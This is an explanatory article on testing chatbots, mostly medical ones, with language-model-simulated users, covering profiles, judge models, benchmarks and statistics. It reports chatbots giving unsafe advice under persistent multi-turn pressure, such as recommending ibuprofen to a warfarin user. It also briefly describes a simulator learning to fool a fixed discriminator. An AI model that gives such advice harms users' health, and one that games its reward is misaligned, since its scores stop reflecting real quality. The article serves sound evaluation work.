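# Testing Conversational AI with Simulated Users Before Release

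## What a simulated user is and what such testing is for

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation so that developers can try out a chatbot or similar system, called the agent under test, before people depend on it. In an invented example, the simulated user plays a man with a sore back who asks a health chatbot what he can take tonight. The chatbot asks whether he takes any other medicines, and he answers, "Just my heart pill." It reasonably suggests paracetamol first, but he says that paracetamol never works for him and that his wife has some ibuprofen. The chatbot tells him ibuprofen is fine if he takes it with food. But the heart pill is warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding.

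In a test, a language model plays the man. The developer gives it a profile, which is a fixed description of the person to play. The profile covers the facts about him (he is 58 and takes warfarin), how he speaks (he knows none of his medicines by name) and how he behaves (he answers the chatbot's questions but volunteers little). The developer also writes a scenario, which sets the situation and goal for one conversation. In this one, his back hurts and he wants relief tonight from whatever is in the house. The chatbot receives only his messages. Afterwards another language model, called the judge model, grades the conversation against written criteria. One criterion might be that the chatbot must find out what the heart pill is before it recommends an anti-inflammatory drug. The developer can then change one line of the profile, so that the man knows the word "warfarin", and run the conversation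 again to see whether the failure goes away.

### Why developers don't just use question lists or volunteers

The older way to test a medical model is to ask it a list of questions and grade the answers. A model that correctly answers that warfarin and ibuprofen don't mix would pass such a test, but it could still fail the man with the sore back, because spotting the danger requires connecting a fact he half stated in one message with a request he made in the next.

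*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) measures how often a test of only the first reply would miss unsafe medical advice. A language model drafted its 500 three-message scripts, and two physicians reviewed every one. In each script, a user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with a swollen face, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication. Two follow-ups then seek the same help in other words, for instance by asking about dosage or putting the question hypothetically. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 26.4% of first replies were unsafe, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply by the end. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later turned unsafe. Grok 4.3 had the lowest share, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 96.2%. The definition of "unsafe" is strict, since usable treatment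 advice counts even when it comes with a warning. The grading looks sound on that definition, because the judge model matched the settled verdict of two physicians on 94.3% of the labels they checked (κ = 0.895, where κ is agreement after allowing for chance and 1 is perfect).

The losses can also be uneven, so a test that measures only accuracy can miss most of the problem. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, presented the options in multiple-choice clinical questions one at a time, as a worried patient might suggest one diagnosis after another. On difficult published cases, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy this way. When the researchers removed the correct answer, the rate at which it correctly rejected every option fell by 29.5 points.

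One explanation is that models guess too early. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split ordinary tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. Average performance across 15 models fell from 90% to 65%. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, offered a full solution too soon, and kept relying on it after new information had made it wrong. The weakness persists in newer models. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative drops of up to roughly 30% when the user's wishes change during the conversation.

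None of this shows that the user has to be simulated. Jamil and Schmitt used fixed scripts, which have the advantage that every model receives identical messages, so any difference in the results comes from the models. But a script can't respond to what the chatbot says. If the chatbot in the example had asked which heart pill the man takes, a script would have moved on to the ibuprofen without answering. Replaying real patient messages has the same problem. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) replayed 238 conversations between patients and verified clinicians from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, with models answering in the clinicians' place. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the third. But the patients had written their follow-ups in reply to a physician, while each model received them after its own answer, and some of the decline may come from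 that mismatch. A simulated user avoids the mismatch by replying to what the agent has just written.

Real people would reply more naturally than simulated users, but it is expensive to recruit enough of them, and to do so again after every change to the system. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 participants to obtain 495 conversations, three on each of 165 customer-service tasks. Laban and Hayashi analysed more than 200,000 simulated conversations. In medicine, testing with real people also has an ethical limit, which Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) give as one reason for simulating patients in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*. Nobody should test a new chatbot on a person with a spreading facial infection, because it might talk them out of going to hospital.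 Healthy volunteers could play the patient without that danger, but they would be acting, and the developer would still have to pay and schedule them.

### From training dialogue systems to testing them

Simulated users are older than large language models, and researchers first built them mainly to train systems. In the late 1990s and 2000s, designers of spoken booking services wanted software to learn by trial and error when to ask a question and when to confirm an answer. In *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain why real people could not provide enough practice. Even a trivial service had more than 100,000 combinations of situation and possible system action, while the usual collection of annotated recordings held about a thousand dialogues, and trials with real callers were slow and expensive. Some early simulators followed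 fixed rules and so lacked the variety of real callers. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical simulator, the bigram model, which estimates from recordings the probability of each user action given only the system's last action, P(user action | last system action). Because it had no memory, a simulated caller could ask to fly from New York and, one question later, to New York. Later designs fixed this by giving the caller a goal. Scheffler and Young mapped out the paths a caller could take and used a fixed goal to determine some of the choices along them, while Pietquin made the probabilities depend on the caller's goal and memory. Agenda-based simulators, which became popular soon after the survey, keep a running list of what the user still has to say.

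Most of these simulators exchanged coded intentions, such as "provide destination: London", rather than sentences. Neural networks then learned users' behaviour from recorded dialogues, which required much annotated data and computing power. By 2023 researchers were prompting a language model with a goal and some example dialogues, according to the short history in *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024). This made simulated users cheap to build and able to talk about almost anything, so they suited testing finished systems as well as training new ones. It also introduced new faults, which the same history lists as invented facts, repetition and goals only partly pursued. The oldest difficulty, the gap between simulator and human, remains. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) names it as the main limitation of training on simulated users, and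 *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) urges caution about language-model simulators for a similar reason.

### Three claims that a test can support

How much the difference between simulated and real users matters depends on what a developer wants to conclude. A test might support the claim that a failure can happen, that it will happen at a certain rate, or that it will affect some groups of users more than others. These claims need quite different evidence, but people tend to move from one to the next without noticing.

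One conversation is enough to show that a failure can happen. This holds even if the simulated user is too polite or too wordy and the mix of profiles looks nothing like the real public, as long as a person could plausibly have written those messages and the agent's reply really was dangerous. A reader can check both by reading the transcript. Laban and Hayashi claim little more than this for their own work. They present simulation as a way to study how models behave, and say explicitly that their conversations do not represent the ones people have with AI.

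A simulated test that finds no failure supports a much weaker conclusion than one that finds a failure. If 500 independent conversations produce no failure, the usual 95% confidence bound (about 3/n for n conversations) puts the failure rate below 0.6%. That bound covers only the kinds of conversation this simulator writes, so a user who behaves in a way the simulator never does could still run into the failure on the first day.

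A claim about frequency needs the whole population of conversations to be right. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum,

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each w is the share of real conversations that belong to one kind of user and situation, and each f is the agent's failure rate in conversations of that kind. Suppose the chatbot in the example fails 40% of the time with people who can't name their medicines and 5% of the time with people who can. A test with equal numbers of each gives 22.5%. If only one real user in ten can't name their medicines, the true figure is 8.5%. Survey data can correct the shares afterwards. They can't correct the f values, which depend on what simulated users do within the conversation: how much they volunteer, whether they push back, when they give up.

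The 61.4% from Jamil and Schmitt is not an estimate of how often health chatbots become unsafe in ordinary use, because all of their simulated users have a serious condition, say they plan to treat themselves, and keep asking.

An experiment with the old booking simulators shows how much a score can change when only the simulated user changes. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues built three simulators from the same recorded dialogues and trained a booking system on each. The system trained on the bigram model scored 129.9 when tested on that model, well above the 108.2 of the best hand-designed system, but 62.9 when tested on the simulator with a goal and a memory. A success rate therefore describes the agent and the simulator together. Zhou and colleagues argue that doing well with a simulator shows that an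 agent can handle that simulator's choices, but not that it would do as well with people, which needs separate evidence. In their comparison, most general-purpose simulators were easier for the agent to handle than people were.

Comparing two groups requires less realism than estimating a rate only if the simulator's error is the same for both groups. The gap in a simulated test equals the real gap plus the difference between the simulator's errors for the two groups, so equal errors cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. There is little reason to expect equal errors, because the developer has deliberately changed how one group talks or behaves, and a language model may portray one group well and turn the other into a caricature.

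Shawon and colleagues tested a decision aid that helps patients choose an antidepressant. The aid's first-choice match for a patient's medical facts was correct 47.6% of the time for simulated patients with limited health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) and 81.9% of the time for those with proficient health literacy. This is good evidence that the aid handles the vaguer wording the simulator produced for the first group poorly. Whether it would do as badly for real patients with limited health literacy depends on whether they write that way. The real gap is smaller if the simulator exaggerates their vagueness, and larger if it gives them medical terms they wouldn't use. A claim about groups therefore requires checking that the simulator is faithful to each group separately, not just to the average user.

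### τ-bench

Much of the evidence on whether success rates with simulated users carry over to people comes from one benchmark, τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced at the company Sierra in *τ-bench* (2024). It has 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer, following written instructions that give the customer's goal and constraints, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has company rules to follow and software tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, a program passes or fails the agent by comparing the database with the state marked as correct for that task. The result is easy to reproduce because scoring doesn't use a judge model, but it doesn't measure whether the agent was clear, efficient or pleasant to deal with. Yao and colleagues also introduced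 a measure of reliability, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. An agent that completes a task nine times in ten has only a 43% chance of completing it eight times in a row. Later audits found faults in some tasks and in the scoring, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. In a successor, τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the simulated customer can also operate tools, as someone on the phone to technical support would. The maintainers released a second successor, τ³-bench, with corrected tasks in March 2026, according to the reference page *τ-bench* on systems-analysis.ru. Zhou and colleagues ran their comparison with people on the original 165 tasks, so any faults in those tasks affect the exact success rates, though people and simulated users faced the same faults.

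## How simulated users are built and a test is run

The simplest simulated user is a general-purpose language model with a prompt, like the customer in τ-bench. Developers who need more control can base the model's replies on a record of facts, add a component that tracks the conversation, or train a separate model on real users' messages.

### A model told to play a user

The instructions can be very short. A prompt in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) contains a goal, some demographics, the conversation so far and a keyword to send once the goal is met. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), this kind of role-play is the usual way to simulate users when training assistants, because it is simple and needs no data from people. Developers can refine the role-play by taking the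 opening message from a real conversation or adding a description of the user's persona.

A prompt sets what the simulated user wants and, roughly, who they are. The user's behavior is harder to control because chat models are trained to write complete, tidy, helpful messages, and people asking for help rarely write like that.

The model playing the user sometimes slips into the assistant's role. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) deliberately provoked this by having the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question and the assistant reply that it wasn't sure and ask the user for the answer. As the user, GPT-4o named an answer in about 61% of cases and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in about 20%, so a stronger assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user. Newer models seem to hold the role better, at least when nobody provokes them. In *Towards User Simulators That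 Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6-Sol passed a check for role-switching and verbatim repetition in 99.3% of conversations.

Every message in a chat model's history is labeled "user" or "assistant", and the model has learned to write the assistant's messages. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* reports that models playing users stayed in role better when the researchers swapped the labels, so that the simulated user's messages were labeled "assistant". Gemma 3 needed a different arrangement. It also began every message with "Okay", which the researchers deleted automatically.

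Simulated users' tendency to reveal too much in their first message has proved harder to fix. In the real conversations that Gul and colleagues analysed, the first message covered 56% of the task's details on average. When models were prompted to act as users, including GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, their first messages covered 70–77%. This makes a test too easy, because the chatbot no longer has to ask about warfarin, for example, if the first message already mentions it.

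### A model tied to a record of facts

A simulated user given only a goal has no fixed medical history, so the model playing the user makes one up as the conversation goes on. A written record prevents most of this and lets the developer choose which facts the user reveals only when asked the right question.

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients of this kind to train a clinical agent. One of them is Wendi, aged 33, whose lips swelled up overnight. Two weeks earlier she started taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can cause such swelling. If the agent asks what she takes, the model playing her must say "a blood pressure pill". It gives the name only if the agent asks for the drug's exact name or class, not if the agent asks generally about her medical history. Wendi also answers only the first question when the agent asks several at once,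 raises one concern at a time and keeps her replies to about 50 words. Before each reply, the model checks a draft against eleven known faults, such as being too cooperative or knowing more than a patient plausibly could.

These rules are only instructions to a language model, which may not follow them. In Liévin and colleagues' sample conversation, the agent asks Wendi for the name of the pill and how long she has taken it, and she answers both questions at once.

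Shawon and colleagues, at George Mason University, number every fact in the record so that they can trace each reply back to it. Their published prompt describes a 34-year-old man with generalized anxiety disorder who speaks informally, hesitantly and sometimes vaguely. If the antidepressant decision aid asks him what treatment he has had, the simulator first selects the facts that answer the question, in this case "[3.2] Individual Psychotherapy". It then rewords the fact as "talked to someone" to match the way he talks. Finally, it writes a reply around that phrase, perhaps "Uh, yeah, I talked to someone for a while", with markers on either side of the reworded phrase and the number 3.2 after it. The output also lists the original fact and the reworded version separately. A program strips out the markers and numbers, so the decision aid receives only the reply itself.

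The log keeps everything the program stripped, which helps a developer find the source of a failure. If the decision aid finishes without recording any psychotherapy, the log shows whether the man ever mentioned it, but not whether he was clear enough. "Talked to someone" could mean a therapist or a friend, and a good clinician would ask which. The vague phrase is a fair test only if the aid can ask and the simulator then gives a clearer answer.

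The markers don't cover invented facts. Most of the ones annotators found were small, such as Tylenol, vitamins or a headache, though invented facts made up 10.0% of the medical concepts in conversations with a distracted patient. Even a small invention can spoil a test. If the man with the sore back mentions a daily aspirin that isn't in his profile, the right advice changes, and the grading criteria no longer fit the conversation.

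### A simulator that keeps track of the conversation

When a simulated user is built from just a prompt and a record, a single model call has to find the relevant facts, remember what it has already said and stay in character. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of models that simulate environments and users in text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that free-form text does little to keep a simulation consistent. A structured state, such as a list of labelled fields, is easier to track and verify. It seems to help more as the conversation gets longer. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a simulator with a shared state outperformed a plain one by a wider margin in later turns, although both used the same underlying model and personas.

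*Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated patient with three components. A state tracker sorts each message from the doctor into one of ten types, a memory bank supplies the matching part of the patient's record, and a response generator writes the reply. If the doctor's question is too vague, the patient asks for a more specific one. If the doctor recommends a test whose results are in the record, the patient reports them. If the doctor asks about something the record doesn't cover, the patient says no.

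That last rule is risky because medical records leave a lot out. A simulated patient who denies any ear injury because the record doesn't mention one is adding a new fact. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generally treats a gap in the record as unknown, and lets the simulator fill in a minor detail only where it would be absurd for a patient not to know it.

TeleMedBench consists of 996 online consultations. Each simulated patient has an ordered agenda of questions to ask, facts to disclose, images to share and decisions to make, and each item has a condition for raising it. In one case from a real consultation, a patient who has had surgery for kidney cancer asks whether postponing a scan could delay the discovery of a recurrence. The patient mentions a worry about radiation only when the doctor proposes more frequent CT scans. On each turn, the simulator answers the doctor,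 looks at the first unfinished item that applies, and raises it only if its condition holds. It introduces at most one new topic per ordinary turn, to counter simulated users' habit of telling everything at once.

The drawback is that the agenda fixes in advance what the simulated patient cares about. For the 417 cases from real Chinese teleconsultations, Zhu and colleagues extracted the agenda from what the patients did. For cases from medical journals, a model finds the real consultation with the most similar symptoms and adapts that patient's behaviour, so the illness and the behaviour come from two different people. The tracker can also misclassify what the agent says. If it classes a clear question as vague, the simulated patient will ask for clarification and the agent will look worse than it is.

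### A model trained on real users' messages

Chat models learn from conversations by predicting what the assistant says next. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM, to predict what the user says next. They used 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. GPT-4o first summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out the details. A conversation of K turns then supplied K + 1 training examples. In the first, UserLM had to write the user's opening message from the summary alone. For each later message, it was also given the conversation so far. In the final example, it had to produce a signal that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply.

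The summary had to be general, because a simulator given a full specification just repeated it. Training worked better when it started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant.

UserLM picks up users' habits, such as when to stop, without anyone having to describe them in a prompt. But the developer has less control over it. UserLM imitates a broad public and has no setting for a particular kind of user, such as a man who can't name his medicines. Naous and colleagues leave simulators of particular groups to future work. UserLM also adds demands that weren't in the task, such as what to name a function in a program. And it often doesn't finish describing the task. In tests by Gul and colleagues, it conveyed only 64% of the details, so an agent can fail because it was never told everything it needed, which isn't evidence of a weakness in the agent.

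Their own model, UserLM-2.0, starts from the same kind of training and then practises whole conversations, each of which earns a reward:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 1 if the simulator avoids copying its instructions, repeating itself and slipping into the assistant's role. Otherwise it is 0, which makes the whole reward 0. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulator conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a second model, the discriminator, judges that a real person wrote the messages, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation once the simulator has conveyed every detail and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too soon. The researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps because, in early experiments, a simulator learned to fool a fixed discriminator within 75 steps by writing fewer, longer messages.

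With UserLM-2.0, 46.2% of simulated conversations were valid, meaning they were both faithful to the task and natural enough. The best earlier simulator reached 14.1%, and 80.2% of real conversations met the same criteria. Discarding the invalid conversations would skew the test by leaving mostly easy ones, because 91% of conversations were valid for tasks with a single detail but only 13% for tasks with seven.

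### Running the test

The steps are much the same for all of these simulators.

1. Choose the profiles and scenarios. To learn what one trait does, vary it and hold the rest fixed, as Shawon and colleagues did when they gave the same 60 medical profiles different ways of speaking. To estimate how the agent would do overall, the mix has to match its users. In TeleMedBench, 31.7% of the speakers in the cases from real consultations have limited health literacy, but only 5.9% of those in the public set, which comes from journals and teaching materials.

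2. Start the conversation. The decision aid in the George Mason study opens with intake questions, while a TeleMedBench patient writes first and may attach documents. The opening should match how people will reach the real system.

3. Limit what each side knows. The agent should never see the profile, and the simulator should never see the grading criteria. Liévin and colleagues also hide the agent's reasoning and tool calls from the patient, who might otherwise confirm a diagnosis that the agent hasn't mentioned yet. In TeleMedBench the simulator sees the names and dates of a patient's images but not what they show.

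4. Decide when it ends. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* describes simulated users who could leave only after the fourth turn and had to stop after the tenth, which excludes anyone who gives up after one bad answer. A TeleMedBench patient leaves once the agenda is finished, the doctor has explained the plan and no questions remain. The rule can matter a great deal. Sabour, Ng and Huang (2026), in *PatientHub*, compared simulated mental-health patients in sessions of up to 15 turns. When the therapist was deliberately dismissive, the only simulator able to walk out did so after 5.1 turns on average.

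5. Grade the conversation against criteria written beforehand.

6. Repeat it. The same profile can pass once and fail the next time, because language models vary from run to run. Naous and colleagues ran each task ten times, whereas Zhu and colleagues ran each case once per model and type of input. Repeats show how reliably the agent handles one user. They don't add users, so ten runs of one profile say less about the overall failure rate than one run of each of ten profiles. After any change to the agent, run the same profiles again.

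### How to grade a conversation

Checking the final state of the system, as τ-bench does, gives the most reproducible grade. PhysicianBench, a clinical benchmark that Zhu and colleagues describe, carries out the agent's orders on a test server and checks the resulting records. But this method can grade only what leaves a record, so it would miss the error of the chatbot that recommended ibuprofen to a man on warfarin, because that advice changed no database.

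A rubric (a list of written criteria) can cover advice as well, though it misses anything its writers didn't think of. In TeleMedBench, the clinical criteria refer to a reference answer for each case, which language models drafted and at least two physicians reviewed. The agent passes a case only if its care plan, communication and use of tools all pass. The best configuration in the main comparison passed 23.4% of cases. The separate grades show that some agents failed because they wrote good care plans but didn't carry them out properly in the records.

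A judge model usually applies the rubric when there are thousands of conversations to grade. The judges in PatientHub can give a yes or no, a score, a label, or the passages that support a verdict. Narrow questions with quoted evidence are the safest, because a person can check the answer in seconds, for example whether the chatbot asked about the patient's heart pill.

Judge models are much less reliable when rating broad qualities, especially realism. Sabour and colleagues warn that judge models' realism ratings can differ from experts' ratings or even reverse them. Gul and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they trained two simulators using a judge model's naturalness ratings as a reward. These simulators passed the naturalness test in 14.0% and 24.5% of conversations, compared with 42.0% for a simulator trained with no reward for naturalness.

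### One model family on both sides

In the George Mason study, GPT-4.1 played the patient and also ran the decision aid. Stripping the markers keeps the patient's profile from leaking to the decision aid, but it can't remove habits that the two share. The patient may describe a pill in vague words that the same model can easily interpret, making the test easier than it would be with a real patient. Or both may have the same gap in medical knowledge, so that the patient never mentions a symptom the decision aid would have overlooked. Shawon and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest repeating part of the test with a patient from another model family.

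Their judge was at least a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. In ResidencyRL, Gemini models play the patient, provide the starting point for the agent and grade the result, so the grader could miss an error that all three share. Blinded clinicians preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of comparisons, and their preference is therefore better evidence than the automatic scores. Using one model family in several roles could also bias comparisons between models. In TeleMedBench, Gemini-3.8-Flash plays the patient for every agent, and Gemini is one of the 12 families under test. If agents find a patient from their own family easier to understand, the Gemini agents have an advantage. Running a sample of the cases with a second simulator would show whether the ranking changes.

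### Fixed profiles and adaptive search

All of these tests use a fixed set of profiles, which the developer chooses before seeing any results. Even the hostile patients in ResidencyRL are fixed in advance. Their instructions cover nine kinds of safety problem at three levels of difficulty and don't change during a conversation. With a fixed set, the developer can compare two versions of an agent fairly and, if the profiles match the agent's users, estimate how often it fails. But the tests reveal only the kinds of failure their designers anticipated, and after enough rounds of fixes the agent may do well only on those profiles.

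An adaptive search chooses each new conversation based on the results of earlier ones. A program, often another language model, drops the profiles that the agent handles well and writes variations on those that make it fail. This is a good way to find rare and dangerous failures, but it can't be used to estimate how often users will encounter them.

The invented health chatbot shows why. Its true failure rate was 8.5%, but it failed 40% of the time with people who can't name their medicines. An adaptive search soon simulates almost only those people, so the failure rate it records climbs towards 40%. The rate climbs again when the search finds that the chatbot does even worse if the ibuprofen comes up late in the conversation. The final figure therefore depends on how effective the search was and how long it ran. In effect, the search replaces each group's share of real users with a share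 that grows whenever the agent fails. Statisticians can correct for this if they know the probability with which the search picked each kind of conversation and how common that kind is among real users, but usually nobody knows either figure for messages that a language model wrote during the search.

A developer can still add failures from a search to a fixed set for testing later versions, as long as they report them separately and don't take a pass on the first rerun as proof of a fix. If a profile makes the agent fail 30% of the time, and the search saved it because the agent happened to fail, the agent will probably pass on the next run even if nothing has changed. To see whether a fix worked, the developer has to run the old and new versions on that profile the same number of times.

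## Which medical, linguistic and behavioural traits to vary

A fixed set of profiles reveals a failure only if one of them can trigger it. The man with the sore back gets dangerous advice because he takes warfarin (medical), calls it his heart pill (linguistic) and says no more than he has to (behavioural). Shawon and colleagues build each profile from separate medical, linguistic and behavioural parts, so a developer can change one part and keep the others the same.

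### Medical traits

The medical part of a profile determines what good advice would be. Varying it can show that the agent overlooks a dangerous combination of medicines, mistakes a severe illness for a mild one or misses a warning sign. The traits to cover are the main condition and its severity, other illnesses, medicines, warning signs, and rare but possible combinations.

It helps to write these profiles in pairs that differ in one decisive fact. Suppose one man says, "My back's been sore since I dug the garden," and another says the same but adds, "and I've gone numb down below." Numbness around the groin can mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine, which needs hospital care the same day. The test should include both men because an agent that sends everyone to hospital would pass a test made up only of emergencies.

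Health records are a good source of realistic facts, but they contain too many. In All of Us, the US research programme whose records Shawon and colleagues used, a patient's record has about 99 features on average. Their simulated patients have eight or nine: age, gender, a few of the 500 features that best predict whether an antidepressant will work, and three to five others for variety. Before adding one of the 500, call it v, a program compares it with each feature s already in the profile:

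RR(s, v) = P(response | s and v) / P(response | s)

Here "response" means that the patient stayed on the antidepressant for at least ten weeks without switching or adding another. The program accepts v only if every ratio is above 0.67 and no higher than 7, which excludes features that nearly duplicate or strongly counteract each other. The researchers acknowledge that this rule may also exclude illnesses that do occur together. The ratio measures how much v changes the chance of response, not how often patients have both s and v. A clinician should therefore read the finished profiles and add important rare combinations by hand. The clinician may also need to add severity, because doctors often describe it in written notes, which the program didn't use.

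Filtering patient records can remove cases that a safety test needs. *PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) built 170 profiles from the records of emergency patients with one of five conditions, including stroke. It left out records that mentioned slurred speech or aphasia (difficulty using language), to keep a patient's fluency separate from the illness. But these are among the best-known signs of a stroke, so the profiles can't be used to test whether an agent recognises them. *PatientSim* also kept only visits with a single diagnosis code, which excludes many complicated patients.

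To check the medical part, compare the transcript with the record to see whether the patient mentioned each important fact and whether the rewording preserved its meaning. In the George Mason conversations, 95% of the facts in the profiles came up at least once. Judging the rewording is harder. When Shawon and colleagues secretly replaced some facts with similar ones, such as "hypertension" with "prehypertension", agreement between their two annotators was κ = 0.30 on the altered facts, compared with 0.73 on the full set. A developer should list the few facts that decide the right advice and check each one, because a general read-through can miss a small change that matters.

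### Linguistic traits

Varying the language shows whether the agent still understands a fact when the patient words it differently. The George Mason scheme has five linguistic profiles, three of which are levels of health literacy. When asked about medicines, a patient with limited literacy mentions "just my morning pill", one with functional literacy says "I take Prozac every morning", and one with proficient literacy says "I'm on fluoxetine, 20 milligrams daily". The other two profiles imitate speech associated with a condition. The patient with depression gives short, flat answers ("Barely sleeping. My head won't shut off."). The patient with illness anxiety disorder, a persistent fear of being seriously ill, asks "what if it's heart failure even though the test was normal?"

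These levels change how much detail the patient gives as well as the vocabulary. "My morning pill" leaves out the drug's name and dose, and the patient with limited literacy is also instructed not to elaborate much unless prompted. So when the decision aid does worse with this profile, the cause could be the everyday wording or the missing information. Separating the two would require one patient who uses everyday words but gives every detail, and another who uses medical terms but gives few details.

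The five profiles are also alternatives, so no simulated patient has both depression-like speech and limited literacy. Shawon and colleagues note that limited literacy is more common among people with severe depression. Crossing the three literacy levels with ordinary, depressed and anxious speech would give nine profiles, including one that combines limited literacy with depressed speech.

Simple measurements can confirm that the levels differ. The replies averaged a US school reading grade of 3.6 for limited literacy, 7.6 for functional and 11.9 for proficient, and the number of medical terms rose in the same order. But the patients with limited literacy wrote more words per reply than those with functional literacy, despite instructions to use short sentences. An automatic depression detector worked even less well, giving the illness-anxiety profile a higher score (0.25) than the depression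 profile (0.20), and may have been responding to distress in general.

Human readers provide a better check if they don't know which profile they are reading. The two George Mason annotators had to choose among the five profiles and agreed moderately well (κ = 0.61). After they settled their disagreements, their choices matched the intended profile about 87% of the time. This shows that the profiles are distinct, but not that they are realistic, because a caricature is easier to recognise than a realistic patient.

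Fluency in a second language is separate from health literacy. A retired nurse who is still learning English might write, "I take anticoagulant, is for heart, every evening." She knows the medical word that the man with the sore back doesn't, although his English is better. PatientSim varies fluency at three levels (basic, intermediate and advanced), which combine the six levels of the standard European scale. Shawon and colleagues don't vary fluency.

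Neither scheme varies dialect, which is a serious gap. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that a customer-service agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. The safest way to write dialect profiles is to start from messages written by speakers of the dialect and have speakers check the simulator's output.

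Even fluent, well-informed patients can be vague about what they feel. Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, thought that PatientSim's patients often gave the doctor too much useful detail, whereas a real patient might begin with "my belly feels weird". They told the simulator to be vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it lasts, and what makes it better or worse. They adjusted the other traits to fit, so a patient with a good memory can recall past illnesses but still describes today's pain vaguely, and a fluent patient may offer their own diagnosis instead of details.

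Three physicians then compared the two simulators' final replies in 41 conversations, without knowing which was which. They preferred the vaguer reply in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and rated the rest as comparable. But they agreed with each other barely more than by chance (0.06 on a scale similar to κ), so the result is only weak evidence that the vaguer patients are more realistic. Physicians who read ten whole conversations found the vagueness plausible, but noticed that some patients suddenly revealed a symptom late in the conversation.

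Before using a vague profile, the developer should ask it a few well-chosen questions and confirm that the missing detail comes out.

Simulations also tend to leave out how well the patient understands the agent. A language model prompted to play a patient with limited literacy still interprets "anticoagulant" correctly, so it can write like that patient yet follow instructions that would confuse a real one. To test this, the developer could have the agent say "avoid NSAIDs" (the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen) and see whether the simulated patient then asks if ibuprofen is all right.

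### Behavioural traits

An agent can understand every sentence and still fail because of how the user behaves. The table gives an example of each main behaviour and a failure it can expose. The first three examples come from Shawon and colleagues, and the last two are invented.

| Behaviour | Example | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | "Yes, I take 20 mg of fluoxetine every morning" | Basic errors, which the other behaviours can then be compared with |
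| Distracted | "also my dog wouldn't eat" | The agent loses track and never gets an answer to an important question |
| Hostile | "What kind of dumb question is that?" | The agent drops the question to keep the peace |
| Withholding | "Just my heart pill." | The agent treats what the user hasn't said as if it weren't there |
| Reassurance-seeking | "But you're sure it's not my heart?" | The agent eventually gives a guarantee that it can't justify |

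Shawon and colleagues sorted 13 patient behaviours from *The Clinical Interview*, a 2019 textbook by Simpson and McDowell, into four categories. "Distracted & Unfocused" has six, including being disorganised and being an unreliable historian. "Adversarial & Combative" has three, such as being angry or demanding. "Reserved & Minimalist" has three, including reluctance to work together, and "Inquisitive & Open Ended" has one, being uncertain what one wants. The researchers added a cooperative category as a baseline and tested only the cooperative, distracted and adversarial categories.

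Leaving out the reserved patient matters most for safety. Hostility is obvious in a transcript, but a patient who withholds information can seem easy to deal with, and the conversation about ibuprofen goes smoothly until the agent gives dangerous advice. Broad categories also hide some behaviours. For instance, "Does not take medications regularly" falls under distraction, but a patient who keeps wandering off the subject doesn't necessarily skip doses. Testing how the agent handles missed doses requires a separate profile that includes them in the medical record.

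Patients who play down their symptoms need a profile too. One might mention chest pain and add that it's probably nothing. Such a patient tests whether the agent judges the symptom or just adopts the patient's tone. PatientSim has an "overly positive" personality, and *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which simulates patients about to leave hospital, has a "minimizer". *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) has a "pleasing" patient who also plays down symptoms. The George Mason scheme has no equivalent.

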